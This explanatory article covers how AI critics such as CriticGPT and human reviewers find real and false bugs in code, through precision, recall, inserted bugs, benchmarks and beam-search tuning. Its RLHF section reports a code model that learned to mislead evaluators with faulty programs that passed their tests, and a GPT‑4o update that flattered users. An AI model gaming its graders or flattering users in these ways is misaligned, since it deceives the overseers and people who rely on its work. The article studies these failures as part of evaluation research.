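# Precision and recall when people and AI critics review code and answers together

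## Missed bugs and false bugs: the two errors of a reviewer

An AI critic is a language model that reads a task and a proposed answer, then lists the faults in the answer. The answer is often code, and its faults are bugs. A human reviewer can write such a list alone or edit the critic's. Any reviewer, human or AI, can miss a real bug or report one that doesn't exist. Research on how people and critics might share this work began because the people who grade AI systems' output for training overlook mistakes.

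### Why people review what models write

Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's responses, usually by comparing several responses to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, because paying people to rate every response during training would cost too much. The developer then updates the first model to make it "more likely to produce higher-rated responses" (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). So if a rater approves a buggy program, it enters training as an example of good work.

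In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small code-writing model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, because their pilot study had shown that people judging a program typically write two or three simple tests. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although correctness had barely improved, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote less readable programs with fewer of the common mistakes that people check for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The reward imitated hurried human checking instead of using actual ratings, but it correlated with the students' judgements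 (0.59) almost as well as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition under which training makes a fault more common. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any fault that a response either has or lacks. In the idealized RLHF they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of the optimization, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If a share p of the original model's responses to a request had the fault, that share changes by

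p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the faulty responses, m₀ the average over the sound ones, and Z the average over all of them. Suppose a fifth of the programs have a certain bug, and m₁ is 1.5 against an m₀ of 1. Z is then 1.1, and the share of buggy programs rises from 20% to about 27%.

The formula gives three cases for a bug. When raters catch it and mark the program down, m₁ falls below m₀ and training makes the bug rarer. When they miss it and the program otherwise looks as good as a correct one, the two averages are equal and the bug stays as common as before. The bug spreads only when the buggy program looks better than the correct one, perhaps because it is simpler or comes with a more confident explanation. An error spread in this way in a version of GPT‑4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, which flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses.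 OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, and later judged that they had probably strengthened the drift towards agreeable answers. It began withdrawing the update within days.

Raters' careless errors do fairly little damage when they are scattered at random. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses, then on some trials secretly showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, which suggests that raters often don't read closely, though the study used chat answers, not bugs. But when Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly ruined the model if they came from the closest calls, but did little harm if they came from the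 clearest ones. Errors on hard cases therefore matter most, and subtle bugs are hard cases. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that OpenAI built a critic because ChatGPT's remaining mistakes become harder for raters to see as it improves.

### What a critic takes in and puts out

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT‑4, to find faults in ChatGPT's answers. It takes a question and an answer and writes a critique made up of comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and objected that a directory with a similar name would pass this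 check. The objection is right, since "/safedir-old/passwords" begins with the same characters.

Later in the same critique, CriticGPT complained that the function opened the file only for reading, which would not suit people who might want to write to it. The task had not mentioned writing. A comment like this, true but too trivial to be useful, is a nitpick. A hallucinated bug is worse, because it describes a problem that does not exist. McAleese and colleagues print a critique of an encryption program that contains at least one hallucinated bug, but they do not identify it. In that critique, CriticGPT correctly warns that the program discards the value that would reveal tampering with the message. It also says that the program imports its encryption library under the wrong name. This appears to be the hallucination, because the name CriticGPT recommends belongs to a related package. The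 tone of the two comments does not show which is wrong, so a reviewer who did not know the library would have to look it up.

A critique can come from a person, an AI critic, or the two working as a team. The people in the CriticGPT experiment were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, and they had a median of five years' experience in Python. Working alone, they read the code and could also run it and consult manuals. They typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique. A contractor teamed with CriticGPT opened a form that already contained its critique, and could then delete, reword or add comments.

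### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a critique is. Precision is the share of its comments that describe real problems worth raising, and recall is the share of the real problems that it identifies. Suppose a piece of code has 10 real bugs and a critique makes 12 comments, 6 of which each correctly identify a different bug. Its precision is 6/12, or 0.5, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. The critique missed four bugs and made six bad comments, and neither ratio can be calculated from the other.

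Precision depends on how nitpicks are counted. If four of the six bad comments are hallucinated bugs and two are nitpicks, accepting every accurate remark raises the critique's precision from 0.5 to 8/12, or 0.67. Here nitpicks count as errors, since a reviewer has to read and dismiss them too.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an AI checker for published AI papers, estimated precision by sampling 60 papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious and judging every flagged issue. Recall depends on the total number of mistakes in a paper, which nobody knows, so the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and counted how many the checker found. The CriticGPT experiment used inserted bugs for much the same reason.

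Both ratios can be very low in practice. *OpenCodeReview*, a 2026 paper on a code-review tool of the same name, compared AI reviewers against 1,505 known review comments. It reports a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20% for its own tool. Two configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a higher recall (23–29%) but a precision of only 7–8%. These precision figures are probably too low, because a comment about a real problem counts as false if that problem is missing from the list of 1,505.

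### Counting by comment and counting by critique

McAleese and colleagues had raters judge, on seven-point scales from no to yes, whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and, separately, whether it contained at least one "fake problem". They did not compute precision comment by comment. Because each rating covers the whole critique, the critique's length affects it.

Suppose each comment in a critique has a 90% chance of being correct, regardless of how long the critique is or whether the other comments are correct. Then the probability that a critique of n comments contains at least one incorrect comment is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

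| Comments in the critique | Precision per comment | Chance of at least one bad comment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 34% |
| 7 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 12 | 0.9 | 72% |

CriticGPT wrote about four comments per critique on average in its standard configuration. A critic that wrote twelve equally reliable comments would look twice as prone to error on the form. These percentages assume that errors are independent, which is a simplification. A critic that misreads one line may base three complaints on it, and such clusters lower the percentages. Longer critiques would still look more prone to error, because adding a comment never removes a false one that is already there.

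Contractors working alone wrote fewer comments than the critics did, so some of the gap between people and critics on this measure may come from length rather than care. The measure also records only whether a critique contains any hallucinated bugs, not how many. A reviewer who removes four out of five saves the next reader a good deal of trouble, but the critique's score doesn't change.

The same divergence appears in OpenAI's figures on factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, where two of its older models rank in opposite orders depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, against 12.9% of GPT‑4o's, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major error, against 20.6% of GPT‑4o's. o3 also made more correct claims per response, 7.7 to GPT‑4o's 6.8. Length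 is a plausible explanation for the reversal, but the differences are small and the per-response count leaves out minor errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) states that error rates are far lower per claim than per response because most responses contain many claims. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra System Card* (2026) still scores a response by whether it contains any error.

### From summaries to code

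The direct predecessor of CriticGPT worked on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate critiques, which are comments that people had written about flaws in short summaries. They then asked reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click and edit. Reviewers with help found about 50% more flaws, mostly by adopting the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. The extra flaws might have been false, so the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, and the summary's writer judged 71% of their comments valid with help and 73% without. Help therefore raised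 recall with almost no loss of precision. But summaries are not hard to judge, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges this, estimating that the job takes about ten minutes. The experiment also did not compare either group of reviewers with the model's critiques alone. McAleese and colleagues made that comparison two years later, using code instead of summaries and a critic trained by RLHF instead of imitation.

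"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" reports that people who edited CriticGPT's critiques made fewer false and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone, but caught no more of the real problems.

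## How bugs are inserted and what they can measure

Recall can be measured only against known bugs, so for the CriticGPT experiment OpenAI paid contractors to insert extra bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to record what they had done.

### The tampering procedure

McAleese and colleagues call inserting bugs "tampering". Most of their material came from the requests and answers that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and took the largest block of code from each. A contractor then inserted a subtle bug into that code.

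Suppose ChatGPT writes a function that drops a student's lowest mark and averages the rest. A contractor might insert a bug by changing the divisor so that it still counts the dropped mark. The contractor would then describe the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code, explaining that the average is too low because the divisor includes a mark that the total leaves out. A bug described this way is called a reference bug, and raters later check critiques against it.

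Contractors also had access to a critic, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed the new bug in at least one of three separate critiques of the same code. A language model's output varies each time, so a critic can catch a bug once and then miss it. If the critic catches a bug with probability q in each critique, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes about 88% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. The rule therefore keeps out only the most obvious bugs, and OpenAI did not enforce it strictly. Even so, it made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

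Contractors had to insert bugs that an AI critic missed, and OpenAI replaced that critic twice during the months of collection. Much of the training data was screened against ChatGPT, and much against an early CriticGPT. Nobody screened the bugs for how hard they were for people to find. Critics still caught more inserted bugs than people did, and the screening can't explain their lead because it selected bugs that were harder for critics.

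Editing by hand might leave traces that give a bug away. To check, the researchers trained discriminators, models that guess whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, so the edits left no easily detected trace. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, which suggests that they were reading the code for faults and not just picking up signs of editing.

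### The questions on the form

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. Contractors tended to rate their own work more generously than independent raters did, although they sometimes preferred a model's critique. In the evaluations, no contractor rated a critique they had written, and raters did not know whether a person or a model had written any of the four. Raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions, then explained their ratings in writing.

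| Question about the critique | 1 means | 7 means | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the bug described above? | Definitely missed | Definitely included | Critique-bug inclusion |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Problems are missing | All problems are mentioned | Comprehensiveness |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes | Trivial comments |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes | Hallucinated bugs |
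| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise | Brevity |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best | Overall preference |

Critique-bug inclusion is the closest of these measures to recall. Raters judge separately whether a critique names each inserted bug, so the share of bugs named is the critic's recall on those bugs. Raters only compare the critique with a description of the bug, so they don't have to find the bug themselves.

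Comprehensiveness is harder to rate than critique-bug inclusion because the rater has to consider everything that might be wrong with the code, including faults that nobody has described. If the averaging function also crashes when a student has no marks, a critique that explains the wrong divisor but doesn't mention the crash still gets a full score for critique-bug inclusion. It should lose points for comprehensiveness if the crash is severe, but if the rater misses the crash too, the critique counts as complete.

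Scores from different raters are hard to compare, since one person's 5 may be another's 3. McAleese and colleagues found ratings more consistent within a set of four critiques, so they often turned scores into wins and losses: a critique that gets 2 for comprehensiveness beats one that gets 1. They summarized the results as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The estimated chance that a rater prefers critic A to critic B is

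1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two critics' ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance. Elo ratings can show that one critic is more comprehensive than another, but they can't show how many bugs either of them misses.

### Why raters need a reference bug

Comparing critiques without a reference bug is difficult for the same reasons that reviewing code is. A critic may make an obscure claim that the rater can't check, or omit an important fault that the rater can't see. The rater may then choose between critiques based on style. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe fault, so the rater has little basis for telling a good critique from a bad one.

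McAleese and colleagues measured how often two raters agreed. Raters agreed clearly more often on whether a critique had named the reference bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. This disagreement was greatest for poorly rated answers from ChatGPT's training data, and considerably lower for code that had an inserted bug and came with a description of it. The description probably explains much of the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the bugs in the two sets of code also differed.

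Noisy ratings also cause harm when they become training data. CriticGPT learned from a reward model that predicted contractors' preferences, and the researchers also tried training critics without tampered code. Those critics did much worse on both inserted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. GPT‑4 scored this test, and the gap was wide enough that the researchers didn't pay people to repeat it. They suspect that low agreement between raters produced a poor reward model.

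Training on inserted bugs also taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. This version, which was trained by reinforcement learning but lacked the standard version's search procedure, did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on ChatGPT's own mistakes. A high score for critique-bug inclusion therefore partly reflects practice at finding the kinds of bugs that contractors tend to insert.

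### Bugs that a person has already caught

The experiment's second test set consists of detected bugs, which are mistakes ChatGPT made itself. In each case, someone rating its answers for training gave the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. Detected bugs are more natural than inserted bugs, but they are easier, in that people working alone wrote comprehensive critiques of them more often. Raters also judged them less severe on average.

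Part of the difference in difficulty comes from how OpenAI chose the detected bugs. The set includes only bugs that the original raters noticed, so recall on it is likely to be higher than recall on all of ChatGPT's mistakes.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a later benchmark, suggests how large this effect can be. It tested AI review agents on real bugs from 98 open-source projects and two large company codebases. Human reviewers had found some of the bugs before the faulty change was merged, while others were found only afterwards. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and was limited to its top five comments, caught 79.6% of the open-source bugs found before merging and 64.2% of those found later, so the bugs that human reviewers missed were harder for the agent too. The true gap may be larger, because the second group includes only bugs that someone eventually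 found.

Inserted bugs can enter the test set without a human reader noticing them first, but a contractor has to think of them and explain them in writing. That probably favours faults with a single location and a short explanation. McAleese and colleagues note that they did not investigate complex bugs that spread across many lines. Neither test set contains the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself and raters miss, which are the ones a critic is most needed for.

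### Inserted bugs do not measure precision

Inserting a bug lets researchers check whether a critique names that bug, but not whether its other comments are correct. ChatGPT's code may have contained other bugs before a contractor edited it, so a comment about something else may be a hallucinated bug, a nitpick or a real discovery. Counting every such comment as false would make precision look too low, as it probably did in the *OpenCodeReview* comparison. Lists of real bugs are also incomplete. *PROBE* (2026), which takes its known bugs from software maintainers' fixes, concluded that coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix.

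One remedy is to judge every comment on its merits. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) does this for 584 code changes, each containing a known defect. It reports both the share of known defects that a review tool identifies and the share of the tool's comments that a developer could act on. The strongest tools identified about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist identified 8.1%. Three language models did the judging, so the usefulness score depends on how well they recognize false comments.

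Another remedy is to include code without the bug. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog. Each pair has one specification, a correct module and a buggy one, and simulation confirmed which was which. Twelve models saw one module at a time and had to decide whether it was buggy. Eleven of them accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, so a test with only buggy modules would have scored those eleven nearly equal. The share of correct modules that the twelve rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT‑4.1 missed fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 in its standard setting (1.8% against 3.5%), but it rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, against Haiku's 1.8%.

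A model that rejects most code will be right about most buggy modules, whatever its reasons. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The CriticGPT form guards against such lucky verdicts because it records whether the critique pointed out the particular bug.

A critic's precision depends on how common bugs are, not only on how often it rejects correct code. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught all 114 buggy modules and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones. Since half the modules in the benchmark are buggy, about 88% of its rejections were right. If only one module in twenty were buggy, about 29% would be. A benchmark with so many buggy modules can therefore make a critic look far more precise than it would be in ordinary use.

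Code that an experimenter believes to be clean may contain real defects, so a false-alarm rate can reflect the experimenter's mistakes as well as the critic's. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 inserted defects and 69 control changes with no inserted defects. Automatic checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 went on to an AI code review. Depending on the model, the review caught between 31 and 46 of those 47 and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. Most of the objections to the controls identified real weaknesses in their code or tests. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) reports two studies of AI critics on scientific work. Dong read every complaint about a supposedly clean item and found that some described real defects in how the items had been built.

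Known faults need checking too. Mahmud found six pairs in which the "buggy" module did the same thing as the correct one and failed its tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models had seemed to miss, and Mahmud removed them. Dong examined 57 programs that had passed their visible tests, failed hidden ones, and drawn no serious objection from critics from three model families. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of them the specification did not settle the behaviour that the hidden tests required. This is weak evidence, because the raters made that judgement after the results were in and one of them was the agent that had run the study. If they are right, many of the critics' apparent misses came from faults in the tests.

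### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

Software testers inserted bugs long before language models could write code, and some hoped to learn more from them than recall. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM described a way to estimate how many bugs a program still contained, now known as error seeding. A tester inserts S bugs and then searches the program, finding K of the inserted bugs and I native ones, which were there already. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the tester has found the same share of each. The program then had about

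I × S / K

native bugs to begin with. Suppose a tester inserts 20 bugs, finds 15 of them, and finds 9 native bugs along the way. The estimate is 9 × 20/15, or 12 native bugs, of which three are still hidden.

Even if native bugs are as easy to find as inserted ones, the estimate is rough. Finding 15 of 20 inserted bugs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91% for the true detection rate, which implies between 10 and 18 native bugs. The error can be larger if native bugs are harder to find. If they are half as easy to find as inserted ones, the 9 that the tester found would imply a total of about 24.

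The estimate works on average as long as the tester's average chance of finding a bug is the same for inserted and native bugs, even if some bugs are harder to find than others. But the tester can't verify this for native bugs, since the hard ones may be those that nobody has found.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the method's assumptions. Programmers had independently written 17 Pascal programs for the same task, and the experimenters made 408 versions, each with one inserted error. They measured an error's difficulty by how long the version ran, on average, before it failed. Some inserted errors were easy to expose and others very hard, and the same was true of the native errors, those already in the programs. The experimenters took this as support for the idea that the two kinds are about equally difficult. They also found that an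 inserted error occasionally corrected a native one, which violates the method's assumption that errors don't interfere with each other. Time to failure also differs from how hard an error is for a reader to notice, since an error can make a program fail at once and still be hard to see in the code.

Mahmud's benchmark has two buggy versions of 42 of its designs, one with a real bug made by a code-writing model and one with an artificial bug made by changing a single operator in correct code. The twelve models read and judged every version, which gives 504 judgements of each kind of bug. They missed the real bug in 28 judgements and the artificial one in 9, and ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than artificial ones.

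Suppose a tester didn't know the number of real bugs and estimated it with Mills's formula, treating each judgement as a separate bug. The models caught 495 of 504 artificial bugs and 476 real ones, so the estimated total is 476 × 504/495, or about 485. That is within 4% of the true total of 504, but it implies that only 9 real bugs escaped, when 28 did. The tester wanted to know how many bugs were missed, and the small difference in difficulty between artificial and real bugs made that estimate about two thirds too low, though it barely affected the estimated total.

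People found the bugs inserted for the CriticGPT study harder to find than detected bugs, so a formula that treated the two as equal would instead overestimate the number of bugs still hidden. The contrast with Mahmud's result may come from how each study obtained its bugs. OpenAI's contractors tried to make theirs subtle, and a person had already noticed the detected bugs used for comparison. Mahmud's artificial bugs were mechanical changes, and a simulator had identified the real ones without anyone having to notice them.

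### What mutation testing adds

Mutation testing uses mechanical changes of this kind to measure the quality of a program's tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a plus sign turned into a minus. The developer runs the tests on every mutant and counts how many mutants make a test fail. Tests that miss many mutants probably miss real bugs as well.

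*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) summarizes three studies of whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults in ordinary software. A 2014 study of several Java projects found that tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch real faults better. A 2021 study at Google found that tests written to catch mutants also caught real bugs in production systems. A 2022 study of a larger collection of Java faults again found a close connection between catching mutants and catching real faults.

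This evidence supports using artificial bugs to rank sets of tests, since a set that catches more mutants than another will probably catch more real faults. But tests that catch 90% of mutants may not catch 90% of real faults, and Mahmud's figures show how much the two miss rates can differ when models read code. Likewise, recall on inserted bugs is better evidence that one critic beats another than of how many bugs either would find in use. Even the ranking can be wrong if one of the critics was trained on the same kind of inserted bug, as CriticGPT was.

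Mutants also work better the more closely they resemble real bugs, according to earlier studies cited in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026). Language models can write more realistic mutants than fixed rules can, but *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that their code fails to compile more often and that they produce more duplicates. Some mutants, whether made by rule or by model, behave exactly like the original program, so they contain no bug for a reviewer to find. Leaving them in a test set makes every critic's recall come out too low, as happened with Mahmud's six faulty pairs.

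### Bugs inserted by models

McAleese and colleagues proposed having models insert the bugs, hoping the results would look more like the mistakes an assistant makes. Others have since built such systems, including one for hardware code described in *BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026). Conventional algorithms analyse the design and choose where a bug should go, a language model rewrites that part of the code, and further algorithms check the result. With three models and five designs, the system produced every bug scenario the researchers had asked for, and each one compiled and made at least two tests fail.

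Requiring each inserted bug to fail a test ensures that it changes what the code does, which removes mutants that behave like the original. It also excludes any bug that the existing tests would miss. This makes the remaining bugs less useful for testing reviewers, who don't need to find bugs that the tests already catch.

*BugPilot* (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing software and kept the bugs that the agents introduced by accident. These bugs were harder for current agents than those in earlier artificial collections, and the mix of types looked more natural. They also made better training material than bugs that agents had inserted on purpose. This is some evidence that inserting a bug on purpose makes it less realistic, even when the same kind of model writes it.

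Benchmarks can also use real bugs instead of artificial ones. Many security benchmarks reconstruct the faulty change from its later repair. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, instead traced 265 vulnerabilities to the changes that introduced them, in nine large systems including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight leading models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. The bugs and their surroundings are real, but the set includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

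### Two lessons about small tests

Measured recall depends heavily on which bugs the experimenter chose. Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments, each with five Python functions and one inserted bug per function, and had Claude review every function five times. The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one page count and a leap-year rule that ignores centuries, and Claude found all five bugs in every run.

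The second experiment used code that is wrong only by the conventions of a particular profession. One function used a straight line to estimate interest rates between two known points, but bond traders use a logarithmic curve. Claude missed this bug in all five runs and flagged something else each time. Of the other four bugs, it found three in every run and one in four of the five runs.

For the third experiment Zietsman gave five more bugs of this kind to four AI tools.

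| Inserted bug concerns | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Which medical code may be the main diagnosis | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| The check digit in a ship's number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| The cost of electricity | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

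Most results are all or nothing, so a tool's average depends largely on which conventions it has learned. In the aviation example, someone had swapped the reserve times for the two kinds of aircraft. In every run, Claude said the swapped values were the official ones.

Small clues also made a large difference. In the first version of the second experiment, the comments in the code stated the convention that the code broke, so Claude only had to compare the two. In the third experiment, an unused import for handling time differences was a clue to the gas-industry bug. Amazon Q found the bug in all five runs with the import and in two after Zietsman removed it. Zietsman picked the bugs to illustrate an argument about what AI reviewers can't know, and five functions per experiment are far too few to estimate how common such failures are. But the results show that an experimenter can move recall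 between 0% and 100% by choosing different bugs.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how repeated runs can make a small test look bigger than it is. Kwon inserted bugs into eight files and ran several versions of an AI review system three times on each file, giving 24 results per version. A version that made a second pass over its own comments found the bug in 22 of 24 runs, while a single-pass version found it in 14. If the 24 results for each version were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017).

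But three runs on the same file are not independent tests, because a system that can't detect the file's bug will probably miss it every time. In three of Kwon's files, both versions found the bug in all three runs. In the other five, the two-pass version found it in 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 more runs. If the versions were equally good, each of those five differences would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance that all five would favor the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the customary threshold of 0.05. One of the five files also lacks a clean copy to confirm what its inserted bug was, and excluding that file raises the probability to 0.125.

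Six of the eight extra finds came from differences between runs, and the second pass added only two, both in the same file. The two-pass version had already found the bug in 20 of its 24 runs after its first pass, using the same prompts as the version that found it in 14. Kwon calculates that a test would need 12 to 25 files to have a good chance of detecting a moderate improvement, and that more runs on the same eight would not make up for having too few files.

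## How a critic alone trades missed bugs against false ones

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to name any particular bug, but also more likely to say something false. McAleese and colleagues saw both effects throughout their project. Models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more of the inserted and detected bugs. The researchers therefore built a search procedure that lets whoever runs the critic choose how long its critiques are.

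### Why longer critiques catch more and mislead more

Part of the trade-off comes from length alone. Even if each comment is as reliable as before, a longer critique is more likely both to name a given bug and to contain an error. If each comment independently has a 20% chance of naming the bug, a critique of two comments has a 36% chance of naming it and a critique of seven has a 79% chance.

Critics tend to put their best findings first, so later comments find less than earlier ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested Claude Opus 5 on open-source changes whose bugs human reviewers had caught before merging. The model's first comment named the known bug in 48.3% of the changes, its first three in 71.2%, and its first ten in 86.0%. A prompt asking for a more comprehensive review lengthened the average list from 5.8 comments to 9.3, but raised the share of bugs named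 in the first ten comments by only 1.2 percentage points. The benchmark did not record how many of the extra comments were false.

*OpenCodeReview* gives some idea of how many extra comments come with higher recall. Its researchers ran two review tools on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code wrote 5,980 comments and matched 435 of the 1,505 known problems, while their own tool wrote 889 comments and matched 301. Claude Code found one more known problem for every 38 additional comments. However, the tools differ in more than the number of comments they write. The researchers' tool has a final stage that checks each comment against the code change and deletes it if the change contradicts it. That stage cannot write new comments, so it can raise precision but not recall.

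Asking a critic to look harder can also make its comments worse without increasing their number. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 174 code changes, each with a known bug. An AI judge sorted the models' comments into those that named the bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, meaning comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant.

| Model and method | Known bugs named | Useful comments per noisy one |
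|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 5.11 |
| GPT‑5.2, told to look for missed bugs | 32.8% | 1.95 |
| GPT‑5 mini, one pass | 18.4% | 2.89 |
| GPT‑5 mini, told to look for missed bugs | 27.6% | 0.91 |

The published rates imply that GPT‑5.2 wrote about 1,320 comments in a single pass and about 1,120 when told to look again, but noisy comments rose from about 220 to 380. Being told to look again probably led the model to report suspicions it would otherwise have left out. Its precision in naming the known bug still rose from 3.6% to 5.1%, because many of the comments it dropped were valid advice about other things.

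Longer lists of findings can also be just as precise as shorter ones. In *PROBE*, which tested ten models on whole codebases, recall was strongly correlated with the number of findings (0.94), while precision varied little. The longer lists came largely from stronger models and higher effort settings, not from pressing one model to report more. But even at constant precision, a list twice as long contains twice as many false findings for someone to check.

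### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT conservative, so its critiques were precise but left out real problems. McAleese and colleagues developed Force Sampling Beam Search, which combines the critic with the reward model from its training, to produce longer critiques without filling them with false complaints. A beam search builds text in stages and keeps only the few best versions at each stage.

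Each comment in a CriticGPT critique follows a quoted passage, so if the program adds the characters that open a quotation, the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. The search runs as follows:

1. Begin a critique with an opening quotation mark and have the critic write 4 different continuations.
2. Score the 4 critiques with the reward model and keep the best 2.
3. Remove the marker that ends each of these critiques, and its last paragraph if that paragraph quotes nothing. Add another opening quotation mark and have the critic write 4 continuations of each critique, making 8 new candidates.
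4. Keep the best 2 again and continue in the same way until there have been 4 rounds.
5. From the candidates of all rounds, choose the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. This matches the paper's general formula, n × [k × (d − 1) + 1], where n is the number of continuations, k is the number of critiques kept and d is the number of rounds. Here, that is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

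The third step lengthens the critiques by making the critic add a comment where it would have stopped. If the code has no further problem, the critic can only invent one or raise a quibble. But the shorter versions remain among the 28 candidates, so the last step can choose one of them if the additions lowered the score too much.

In an invented example of the last step, three candidates have 2, 4 and 6 quoted passages, and the reward model gives the longer ones lower scores.

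| Candidate | Passages | Reward score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| C | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The modifier is the maximum reward the search can lose for each added passage. Moving from A to B lowers the reward by 0.15 per added passage, so the search selects B once the modifier exceeds 0.15. Moving from B to C lowers it by 0.3 per added passage, so the search selects C once the modifier exceeds 0.3. A modifier of 0 therefore selects A, 0.2 selects B and 0.4 selects C.

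The formula rewards false and true comments equally, so only the reward model's score keeps false comments out. If the reward model fails to detect that a confident complaint is wrong, the search may add that complaint at any setting.

Reward scores have no natural unit, so the researchers chose modifiers by the length of the resulting critiques. The four values they used led CriticGPT to quote an average of 2, 3, 4 and 5 passages per critique. The third is the standard configuration. Changing the value doesn't require retraining, so a developer can choose it when deploying the critic.

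Other developers have had to discourage length instead. *Sphinx* (2026) describes a code reviewer trained on a reward that depends on how many checklist items its comments satisfy. Longer comments tend to satisfy more items, so the reward includes a length penalty. OpenAI told its contractors to favour concise critiques without nitpicks, so a reward model trained on their ratings probably already gives padded critiques lower scores. That would explain why OpenAI's search could add a bonus for length without always choosing the longest critique.

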